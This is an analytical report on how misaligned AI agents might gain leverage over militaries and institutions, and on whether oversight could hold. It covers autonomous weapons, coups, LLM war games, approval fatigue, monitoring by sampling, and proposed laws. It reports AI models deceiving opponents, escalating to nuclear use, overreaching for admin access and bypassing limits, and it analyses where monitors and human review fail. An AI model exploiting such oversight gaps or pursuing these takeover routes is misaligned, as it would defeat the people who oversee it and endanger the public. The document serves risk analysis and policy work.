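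The dispute was about what people may do with an obedient model, so it is not evidence of misalignment, but it is relevant to how an agent could gain access to military force. A limit on autonomous weapons that exists only in a supplier's contract lasts only as long as the customer accepts it, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), therefore recommends that Congress set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions.

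The world's best-funded military thought it might need 180 days to remove a model that it officially regarded as a danger. It could surely cut a model's network access much faster in an emergency, but the model's work would stop too.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) broke the story for CNN in September. According to the passages that Slashdot reproduces, armed personnel were preparing to board and planes were in the air when officials examined the intelligence report more closely. They found that an analyst at special operations command had used AI to help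 compile it, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

Ornedo reports that the analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached a conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn that conclusion into a formal report, which looked to readers like an ordinary intelligence product. One source called it "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

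The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon would not discuss it. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or the government's own. It is also uncertain whether boarding the ship would have led to fighting. Still, the episode shows that a model with no access to weapons can cause armed forces to act if people believe what it writes. In its memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of this danger and expects such tools to cause misidentified targets and unintended escalation even where a person formally remains in control.

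Nothing suggests that the chatbot had an aim. A misaligned agent in its place could choose when to give false reports and make them consistent with one another. But it would have trouble getting the result it wanted, because it could not be sure how admirals or the Chinese government would react. It could therefore cause a crisis through its advice more easily than it could gain control from one.

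### What happens when nobody can refuse

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes an army as a network that breaks large orders into small ones. An order to "take and hold this island" becomes instructions to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare landing craft and fire at particular targets. This works only if people nearly always obey, but they keep a little independence. A unit can question an order that doesn't fit what it sees, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful", so a corrupted commander can't count on every unit to carry out a bad order.

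Replacing people with machines that always obey removes this check one layer at a time. When one piloted aircraft directs several drones, the drones replace human wingmen who might have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and assigns the individual attacks itself. Torges sees no reason in principle why this should stop before a single person commands a fully automated force. A hacker, an officer planning a coup or a misaligned system that captured that top position would then control the whole force. The danger starts well before this extreme, because it depends on how few positions control a decisive share of the force.

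A small calculation shows how much the human check could matter. Suppose that an illegal plan needs ten commanders, and that each one independently complies with a probability of 80%. The chance that all ten comply is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. If one automated system that never refuses does the work of all ten, the chance is 100%.

Real commanders don't decide independently. They share the same training, read the same briefings and often answer to the same general. They also watch each other. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coups are largely coordination problems, in which officers try to join whichever side they expect to win. Suppose the order looks lawful half the time, and each commander then has a 98% chance of complying. The other half of the time it looks suspicious, and each has a 62% chance. Each commander still complies 80% of the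 time on average, but the chance that all ten do is now about 41%.

| Who receives the order | Chance that all ten positions comply |
|---|---|
| Ten commanders who decide independently | 11% |
| Ten commanders who see the same evidence | 41% |
| Ten copies of a model that together refuse one such order in five | 80% |
| One automated system that never refuses | 100% |

The third row matters because developers could train military systems to refuse illegal orders. Copies of one model would tend to make the same judgement, so ten of them would provide about as much protection as one commander. The 11% is the most favourable estimate of the human check, and replacing people appears to weaken the check less when compared with the 41%. But watching each other can also help people to refuse. In August 1991 the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, other units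 held back, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days.

Torges is right that automation removes the safeguard of human refusal, but that safeguard was always weaker against deception than against a superior's obviously criminal orders. Hardly any officer would knowingly follow an AI agent's order to attack the government, so an agent would have to forge an order or give people false reasons for a real one. The personnel preparing to board the Chinese ship had no reason to refuse, because the report looked genuine.

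### Borrowing safeguards from nuclear weapons

Torges takes three kinds of protection from nuclear states, which have long had to manage overwhelming force controlled by a few people. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders, which cryptographic authentication helps ensure. Containment limits how much of the force any one position can control and avoids weaknesses shared by every unit. Soundness of command requires checks on the orders themselves, such as requiring a second person to agree or having subordinate units refuse illegal orders.

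Authentication protects well against an outside hacker but less well against a misaligned agent that already holds a legitimate position, because that agent can sign its orders with valid keys. Protection against such an agent depends mostly on containment, which in turn depends on details that a procurement office may not consider. Ten separate drone commands offer little containment if they all run the same model, just as ten banks with one supplier can fail together. Buying from several developers would help, though models from different companies often make similar mistakes.

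Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two protections, since both defend their control, and to resist soundness of command because it constrains them. American nuclear practice fits this prediction. Launch crews need two people to act and weapons need codes to work, but the president can order a launch without anyone's consent. Governments are probably least likely to adopt the third protection for automated forces by requiring a second person to approve the top leader's orders, but it is the only one that would stop a leader who wanted to use those forces for a coup.

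### How much force would be enough?

An agent that wanted power would not have to capture a whole army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could stop other forces from intervening. In the example of the ten commanders, a plan that needed any eight of them, rather than all ten, would succeed about 68% of the time instead of 11%, even if they decided independently.

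The study is mainly about people who use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines that obey only the head of state, or an AI company's chief executive could have secret loyalties built into models before the military buys them. In one scenario, officials facing a tense rivalry hurry to buy robot soldiers and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority. All of this depends on AI far more capable than today's. The study also describes how a human coup could become an AI takeover. If the plotters' AI systems were only pretending to be loyal, the coup might succeed only until the systems took power from the plotters.

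A misaligned agent that took that route would not have to persuade soldiers to obey a machine, because they would think they were obeying a general. But it would need a general who was willing to try, which makes the risk depend heavily on a country's politics.

Khursheed and TurnTrout state the danger most directly in the title of their post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over* (August 2026). TurnTrout is the pen name of Alexander Turner, whose theorems about power don't cover how an agent would get it. Autonomous weapons would be one way to get it. Steckler lists three routes to hard power, of which taking over existing weapons requires the least from an agent because someone else has already built them.

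The plan would still work only if the robots accepted orders over a network, the agent had access to enough of them, and people couldn't stop them before their batteries ran down. Keeping control would be harder than taking it, because machines need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and people still provide nearly all of these. A force of robots could help an agent kill officials or seize a building this decade, but holding a country would take either willing human helpers or an industry that runs without people.

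### Supplies as a source of power

In the scenario by Bollinger and colleagues, the defence ministry's logistics agent decides which units have fuel, spare parts and ammunition, but it commands no weapons. After six months, the ministry can't easily override it. Its control over supplies gives it a great deal of influence, because a brigade without fuel can't carry out any order, lawful or not. But the agent can only use this influence to keep forces from moving, since it can't send them anywhere.

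Forethought's few battalions, however, had to prevent loyal units from intervening. An agent could help a small armed group succeed by keeping those units short of fuel for two days, and its decisions might later look like ordinary mistakes. The agent in the scenario has no such plan and only pursues efficiency too hard.

Logistics is the least technically demanding route, since armies have used planning software for decades. Supply schedules aren't generally seen as weapons, and rules that require a human decision before each strike don't cover them. Supply officers do have a strong check, because they can count the shells in a depot. Bollinger and colleagues rate procurement and budget records as easy for outsiders to check for this kind of drift, but only moderately revealing. Defence ministries keep many of these records secret, so outsiders would probably see less there than in a health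 ministry.

### What language models do in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first systematic experiments. In each game, eight copies of one model each led a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations, which started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

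All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to enter arms races with each other. In the game without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes were rare. The worst model, GPT-4-Base, explained one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." It had not had the safety training that models get before release.

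Those models are now very old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, sent a public signal and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. Accidents in the game could make an action more violent than the one the model had chosen.

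At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear attacks on cities and strategic forces were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave way to its opponent, and at most they reduced the level of violence. When one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the other de-escalated only 18% of the time. The models also deceived each other without being instructed to, by signalling restraint and then attacking. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known deadline.

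We can't infer from the 95% figure how often a model in a real command post would start a nuclear war. The models knew that no one could die, and games about nuclear crises encourage players to explore nuclear options. Payne's 21 games all used the same rules, and different available actions might have changed the result. The study also had no human players for comparison, and people can be reckless in simulations too. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with more than 100 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably.

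War games are better at revealing weaknesses that a tester should look for. For example, an army that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have missed the effect of a deadline and thought the model a cautious adviser. The games are much weaker evidence about power-seeking. Payne's models escalated on behalf of a country they had been assigned to lead, so they were aggressive in that role but did not turn against the country. Their deception is closer to what the takeover scenarios require, but deceiving an enemy is part of a leader's job in wartime.

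### Crewed tanks and slow contracts

Armies are slow to change, which is the best reason to doubt that an agent could soon command one. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out in August 2026 that much military equipment is offline and needs a crew, that procurement is slow, and that the drones in service use narrow AI.

An American Abrams tank, for instance, has a crew of four. An agent that controlled every computer on its base could delay spare parts but could not drive the tank. Replacing such equipment takes a long time. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that major weapons programmes needed almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version. Many projects never get that far. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, an older assessment from Georgetown University, expected a good share of the research on autonomy to come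 to nothing or to produce equipment that troops rarely used.

Narrow AI is another barrier. A program that recognises armoured vehicles has no goals beyond the next few seconds of flight and couldn't understand a plot. The small chip on a cheap drone couldn't run a frontier model either, so an agent would have to direct the drones from elsewhere by radio. ARI observes that autonomy is most valuable where communications fail, and that in those conditions no human can step in to correct a fragile system. Jamming that cuts a drone off from its human operators would usually cut it off from a distant agent too.

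Some of these barriers will probably last longer than others. Crewed ships and aircraft will make up most of the major powers' strength well into the 2030s. Drone fleets change much faster. Ukraine builds millions of drones each year and changes the designs within months. Software for staff officers faces almost no barrier, since one strategy sets a goal of having new models in use 30 days after release, and a chatbot's mistake has already ended up in an intelligence report. Over the next few years, an agent is therefore much more likely to influence armed forces through advice and logistics than by giving orders to machines. While that holds, it will need soldiers to carry out whatever it wants done. CSET also warned that forces may adopt AI too eagerly and use it before they understand how it can go wrong. Competition with rivals makes this more likely.

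### Nuclear command

Nuclear weapons are the most destructive force an agent could try to control and probably the hardest to reach. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Leaders have selfish reasons to keep this agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that an elected leader who proposed to delegate the decision would soon lose office, and that authoritarian rulers are even less willing to share it. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

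The Soviet Union is a partial counterexample. In the 1980s it deployed Perimeter, which could pass on nuclear launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership, though by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve. Fear of losing the ability to retaliate can evidently make a government automate more than it would like.

A promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands also covers only part of the system. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* separates the president's authority over the weapons from the sensors, communications and computers that support it. A military can add AI to these supporting systems without changing that authority. The AI might sort satellite data or summarise a warning, and if the summary is wrong, the president could rely on it while still formally in control. War on the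 Rocks' *When the world's at stake* therefore argues that preventing AI from seizing the weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a February 2026 roundtable saw considerable room for policies to reduce the dangers of AI in these systems.

A power-seeking agent would have little to gain from a nuclear war, which would destroy power stations, data centres and chip factories that the agent could not replace. Threatening a nuclear war would be more useful, but the agent would have to convince a government that it could launch, and authentication codes and offline equipment are designed to make an unauthorised launch impossible. An agent that misreads events is a more realistic danger than one that wants to launch, and even an aligned agent could make that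 mistake.

On the night of September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the computer and correctly judged the report a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship similarly doubted a computer, and they had time to go back to the sources. A president who must decide whether to launch before incoming missiles land may have only minutes to do so.

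## Which assumptions about deployment and oversight carry the argument?

The case for lasting AI influence over institutions assumes that people like Petrov, who question what a computer tells them, will usually be absent, too busy or overruled. It rests on six assumptions about how organisations deploy and supervise agents:

1. Agents receive broad permissions.
2. Competition or war hurries their deployment.
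3. The people who review their work stop checking closely.
4. Tests fail to predict how they behave in use.
5. They become too costly to switch off.
6. Organisations ignore early warnings.

Most of the available data comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### Do agents get broad permissions?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that nearly half of active users had written standing rules that let the agent run some commands without asking. Almost all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow, for example, any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do nearly anything.

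Agents also try to get more access than they need. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it.

Other figures are more reassuring. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. People also gave agents less freedom than the models could have handled. In Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes.

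Claude itself classified the actions behind these averages, and privacy rules kept researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. An agent that edits a file 500 times counts for more than one that makes a single large payment. Humans were involved in 67% of actions on the most complex tasks and 87% on the simplest. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, so the study provides little evidence about government ministries.

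If organisations kept permissions narrow, an agent could still waste money or give bad advice, but it would struggle to accumulate influence. The remaining danger would come from agents that bypass those limits, as OpenAI's did in July.

### Apollo's limits and what they cost

Stix and colleagues want organisations to narrow an agent's access before they deploy it. They start with the deployment context, meaning where a system works and what it does there. A system that transliterates old documents in a military archive is much less dangerous than one that helps to choose targets, although the armed forces use both. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and if complexity or lack of time could let the damage spread before anyone reacted. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

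The organisation then asks whether the task requires each affordance and what else the agent could do with it. For instance, an email account for sending delivery notices also lets an agent write to strangers. If the agent must have the account, permissions can restrict how the agent uses it. Here Stix and colleagues apply the security principle of least privilege, under which nobody gets more authority than the task requires. They propose repeating the whole exercise at set intervals and whenever the risks change.

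For the defence ministry's logistics agent, this might mean letting it read inventories and draft orders but not open cloud accounts or add suppliers, and requiring an officer to approve any large change of route. The agent could then no longer rent servers for copies of itself. It would also be slower, which is a drawback because the ministry bought it for its efficiency.

Stix and colleagues concede that their limits make AI systems less useful, but they don't estimate the loss. Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most human approvals, gives a rough indication. Anthropic found that, among business customers who had adopted it, auto mode users completed about 25% more code changes. If the mode caused the whole difference, a firm that insisted on manual approval would complete about a fifth fewer code changes than it would with auto mode. The true loss is probably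 smaller, since productive teams may have been quicker to adopt the mode.

Losing a fifth of output matters much more to a software company in a crowded market than to a ministry that would otherwise risk its supply lines in a war. Even where an organization accepts that loss, the limits on the agent hold only while staff maintain them and the agent can't persuade people to lift them or break through them itself.

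### Does competition or war hurry deployment?

Competitive pressure has already affected some decisions, such as Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 and the Pentagon's goal of adopting new models within 30 days. But it doesn't always decide the outcome, since OpenAI delayed Astra.

There is much less evidence about war. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. Such wars are common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its data begin in 1946.

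Kempkey and colleagues suggest three ways these wars could make loss of control more likely or more harmful. An army short of time might deploy a system before anyone has aligned it properly. A government that has lost officials and money to a long war might let AI take over intelligence or administrative work, with wide access and little supervision. And if a system went wrong inside a war zone, outsiders might not notice, might not be able to trace the harm to AI, or might be unable to enter safely to shut it down.

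Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three main hypotheses and decline to quantify it. They acknowledge little direct evidence for how war affects loss of control. Each mechanism also requires smaller states or armed groups to obtain very capable AI, and nobody knows when they will.

War could even reduce the risk. An army that can't risk a failure may prefer reliable equipment to clever equipment, and satellite images may make events in a war zone easier to follow. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition will create anyway. Their paper lists mechanisms worth testing, but it shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of the risk by much.

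If nobody were in a hurry, agents would still spread because they are useful. But organisations would have more time to test them and learn from small failures, so the danger would come later, when people were better prepared.

### What happens to people who approve things all day

Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

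The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Fatigue clearly mattered, but the testers blocked only about 17% even early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Most of them hardly checked at all, so the assumption that people "stop" checking closely is too generous for this group.

Adding human review to the automated check barely helped. The check missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught six of those, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, which suggests that a second reviewer adds little when both overlook the same things.

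The testers were not working on their own code, and nothing they cared about was at stake. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. But the result is consistent with older research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one, partly because they missed events the aid failed to point out. The annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite also supports this result.

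Experienced users do supervise in other ways. In Anthropic's February study, newcomers let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and danger isn't among the common reasons listed. People who interrupt to get better code may not notice a harmful action that leaves the code working.

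Careful review would make it much harder for an agent to break rules repeatedly, but it would do less against the ministry's logistics agent, whose decisions all looked reasonable. Automated checks could also make up for tired reviewers, although a model's stated reasoning can mislead those checks, as Mythos 5's did. Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial examples, which helped Anthropic reduce the share of attacks that the check missed from 12% to 7%.

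### What a 2% sample misses

An agent may take thousands of actions a day, far more than people can read. Suppose that reviewers check a share r of them at random and recognise every harmful action they see. The chance that n harmful actions all go unseen is

P(all unseen) = (1 − r)ⁿ

The table uses a 2% sample. Its last column assumes that reviewers recognise only 13.6% of the harmful actions they look at, the same rate as Anthropic's testers.

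| Harmful actions | All missed, perfect reviewers | All missed, reviewers like the testers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 36% | 87% |
| 200 | 2% | 58% |

Sampling works well against repeated misconduct if reviewers can recognize it. If they recognized every harmful action they saw, raising the sample from 2% to 6% of the agent's actions would give them about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 50 harmful actions. To have the same chance of catching a single decisive action, they would have to review 95% of the agent's actions. Finding that action afterwards might not help if the agent had already deleted the only backup or sent the money abroad.

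Irreversible actions therefore need approval beforehand. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are typically irreversible, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a week would produce 80 for a person to approve, fewer than the 200 they would read in a 2% sample. But if that person were as inattentive as the testers, a decisive action would still get through 86% of the time. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them but only 3% of its individual requests, so people seem to think harder when a decision is rare and substantial. An organisation could use this by presenting irreversible actions one at a time, with their consequences, and it could also run an automated check.

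Deciding which actions are irreversible is harder. An officer could have reversed any one of the logistics agent's changes the next day, but after six months the changes together were very difficult to undo. Neither a random sample nor an approval rule would catch this combined effect. Staff would have to compare totals over months to see, for example, which suppliers had gained business and which units' stocks had fallen.

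### Control can fail when nobody resists it

Barrett and colleagues examine such failures with a method from safety engineering called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) and its hazard analysis, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). They treat an organisation as a control loop. The people in charge are the controller, and they send instructions to a process that includes the AI system. They use feedback about what happened to maintain a mental picture of how the process works. An accident can follow if they fail to give a necessary instruction, give an unnecessary one, give one at the wrong time, or keep one in force for too long or too short a time.

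All this can happen while every component works as its designers intended. Suppose the ministry's agent has no hidden aim, and its dashboard shows delivery times and costs but not how many days of ammunition each forward unit holds. Both measures improve, so the officers reasonably conclude that supplies are in good order and leave the agent alone. Nobody has lied to them or resisted an order, but they have lost control of the forward units' ammunition stocks, which they most needed to control, and they don't find out until the fighting starts, when it is too late.

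Feedback can also arrive late or be wrong. CrowdStrike's faulty automated check, for example, was in effect a broken sensor. An update can change a system's behaviour and leave people's understanding of it out of date, and some systems act faster than anyone can respond.

We can't tell from the analysis how often any of this happens. It covers people operating a single system that contains AI, but not groups of interacting agents or the managers and regulators above the operators. Even so, it makes the argument about misalignment more plausible, because an agent with bad aims could exploit a missing measurement without hiding anything. It also suggests a simple remedy in cases like this one, which is to put the ammunition figure on the dashboard.

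### Can tests predict behaviour in use?

An organisation bases much of its view of an agent on tests. These can mislead if the agent has learned the wrong goal or recognises that it is being tested. Barrett and colleagues add that conditions may change after deployment, and that testers can overestimate a model's abilities and give it work it cannot do.

Even if an agent behaves the same in testing and deployment, testers can't rule out rare failures. If it completes 1,000 test runs without a harmful action, its true rate of harm could be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, an agent that did 10,000 similar tasks a month would cause harm about 30 times.

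Tests can still show which of two arrangements is safer. Anthropic examined a sample of real Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a ratio of about 2.6. The experiment with planted commands also favored auto mode, but by a much larger margin: testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated check did. The two results are only loosely comparable because the studies measured different things and real users chose their own mode. Still, anyone relying on the experiment would have chosen the safer mode, though they would probably have overestimated its benefit.

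If tests reliably predicted behaviour, buyers could reject misaligned agents before giving them any access. The argument would then hold only if organisations deployed agents they knew to be unsafe. The executives in *AI 2027* come close to doing so, but thousands of banks and ministries would be much less likely to make the same choice.

### When is an agent too costly to switch off?

People can know that they should switch an agent off and still not do it. Barrett and colleagues list economic, operational, political and psychological reasons for this. Without the agent, the organisation may lose revenue or be unable to run an essential service. Powerful investors may want it to keep running, and leaders who staked their reputations on it may not want to admit a mistake.

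These costs matter most when the evidence against the agent is inconclusive. In an invented example, a hospital group sees a 5% chance that its scheduling agent will cause $100 million of harm, an expected loss of $5 million. If switching the agent off would mean two weeks of disruption at $1 million a day, or $14 million, the group will probably keep it. But if staff have practised working without the agent and need only two days to adjust, the cost falls to $2 million and switching it off is clearly better.

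So far, there is little evidence of dependence this deep. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but many could switch to a competitor's. Customers also coped when the Fable and Mythos models went offline in the summer. The best evidence for deep dependence is the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude. None of these cases involves an institution that had already let go of the people who could do the work without AI.

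If operators could still switch off a misaligned agent without much disruption, it might cause a bad accident, but it couldn't keep control of an institution unless it stayed unnoticed or kept copies running elsewhere.

### Do people act on early warnings?

OpenAI had a warning in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Barrett and colleagues warn that when no accident occurs, people may take the quiet period as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary and relax them, although they may only have been lucky. These weaknesses add up, and a later incident can expose several at once. Barrett and colleagues suggest regular audits and a formal review of every significant change, because these can reveal a weakened safeguard before an accident exposes it.

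Two days after OpenAI published an account of the July attack, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a "kill switch" bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu says that it would also require companies to report incidents and preserve forensic records. One supporter points out that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

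According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) cited developers' loss of control over colluding agents and favoured independent monitors inside AI companies.

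Some lawmakers did listen, but none of these bills had become law by early December. The White House acted sooner. Its Super Intelligence Force ("SI Force"), which President Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

If companies and governments reliably acted on the first serious incident, the slow routes to influence would probably fail, because they leave months for such an incident to occur. But a sudden attack might give no warning that anyone could recognise in time.

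### Duties in force and bills in Congress

Current legal duties on loss of control apply mainly to developers. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess and mitigate this risk, but the underlying AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry's logistics agent could therefore be exempt.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stix and colleagues note that it also requires them to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control, but the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that gradually made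 itself indispensable to a supply chain might meet neither condition until it was too late. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

These laws help mainly with testing and warnings. The bills before Congress would go further.

| Proposal | Main change | Assumptions it would weaken |
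|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external use. The government can block unsafe models, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight | Haste, weak review, failed tests |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Haste, failed tests |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations evaluate models, and the government can block dangerous ones, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Failed tests |
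| AI Kill Switch Act | The largest developers must be able to shut their systems down | Cost of switching off, in part |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tracks how far AI develops its own successors | Ignored warnings |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three, and the only one with bipartisan support. It would cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because a misaligned model could do a lot from inside its developer. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

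The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is delay. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that agents can handle keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times before those measures began, reaching 32 times today's length.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. But as Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three regulate the companies that build frontier models. None would stop a bank or a ministry from giving an agent more access than its job requires, or from dismissing the people who could do that job without it.

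### Which assumptions matter most?

The argument depends most on the assumption that agents are given broad permissions. Without them, an agent would have to break through its limits to gain leverage over an institution. The second most important assumption is that switching the agent off would be very disruptive. Otherwise, the agent could cause a damaging accident but not keep control. The third is that people ignore warnings, since every slow route to control needs months in which nobody acts on what they see.

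The assumption that tests miss misalignment ranks fourth, because organisations sometimes deploy a system despite bad results. Weak review ranks fifth, because automated checks can partly replace human reviewers, and even attentive people could miss a bias spread across hundreds of reasonable decisions. Haste ranks last, because agents would spread without it.

The assumptions that matter most to the argument tend to have the weakest evidence. Anthropic's experiment on human review was large and its result was stark, and commercial haste is well documented. The data on permissions is good for programmers but poor for everyone else. The argument can hardly do without the assumption that institutions will depend too heavily on their agents to switch them off, yet nobody has identified a hospital, bank or ministry that could not manage without its agent. This is the best assumption for a sceptic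 to attack. It is also the one institutions can still do most to prove wrong, by keeping people who know how to do the work and having them practise it with the agent switched off.

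## Could people notice and take control back?

Practice in working without an AI agent helps only if someone notices a problem and decides in time to switch the agent off. A government could send police or soldiers to enforce that decision, so whether people can take back control depends partly on whether an AI system could defeat those forces.

### Steckler's case

Steckler thinks an AI is very unlikely to overthrow a government by force. It would have to want to, be physically able to defeat or deter armies, and find people careless enough to give it the means. Steckler assumes the motive for the sake of argument and considers three ways the AI could get the means.

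The AI could turn existing weapons against the armed forces if they had handed control to AI-enabled drones and similar systems, as this scenario usually assumes. But the United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of their equipment is guarded, offline and operated by people. Even with total control of the internet and the power grid, a swarm of agents could have disabled virtually none of the attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones in Steckler's own company. The military is also slow to modernise, and its nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

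The AI could instead build its own weapons, but it would have to construct autonomous factories, take over existing automated ones, or persuade enough people to do the manufacturing. Or it could make armies stand down. It could threaten or persuade their leaders to give the order, which would work only if the troops obeyed, or it could control something so dangerous, such as the nuclear arsenal, that nobody dared to fight.

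Steckler thinks each unlikely step makes a takeover as a whole less likely, and that overcoming the physical obstacles would take long enough for people to become more alert to the danger. Steckler also thinks that talking about takeover is politically unwise because defence officials are likely to dismiss it. They might listen to warnings about poorly controlled AI in today's military systems, and many remedies for that problem would also reduce the risk of takeover.

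The point about offline equipment is hard to answer. It counts heavily against the kind of defeat Karnofsky described in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), in which AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The point counts for less in the slower scenarios about ministries and supply chains, where the government never sends soldiers to the data centre because it depends on the agent or doesn't know that anything is wrong.

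### One route is enough, and an agent could wait

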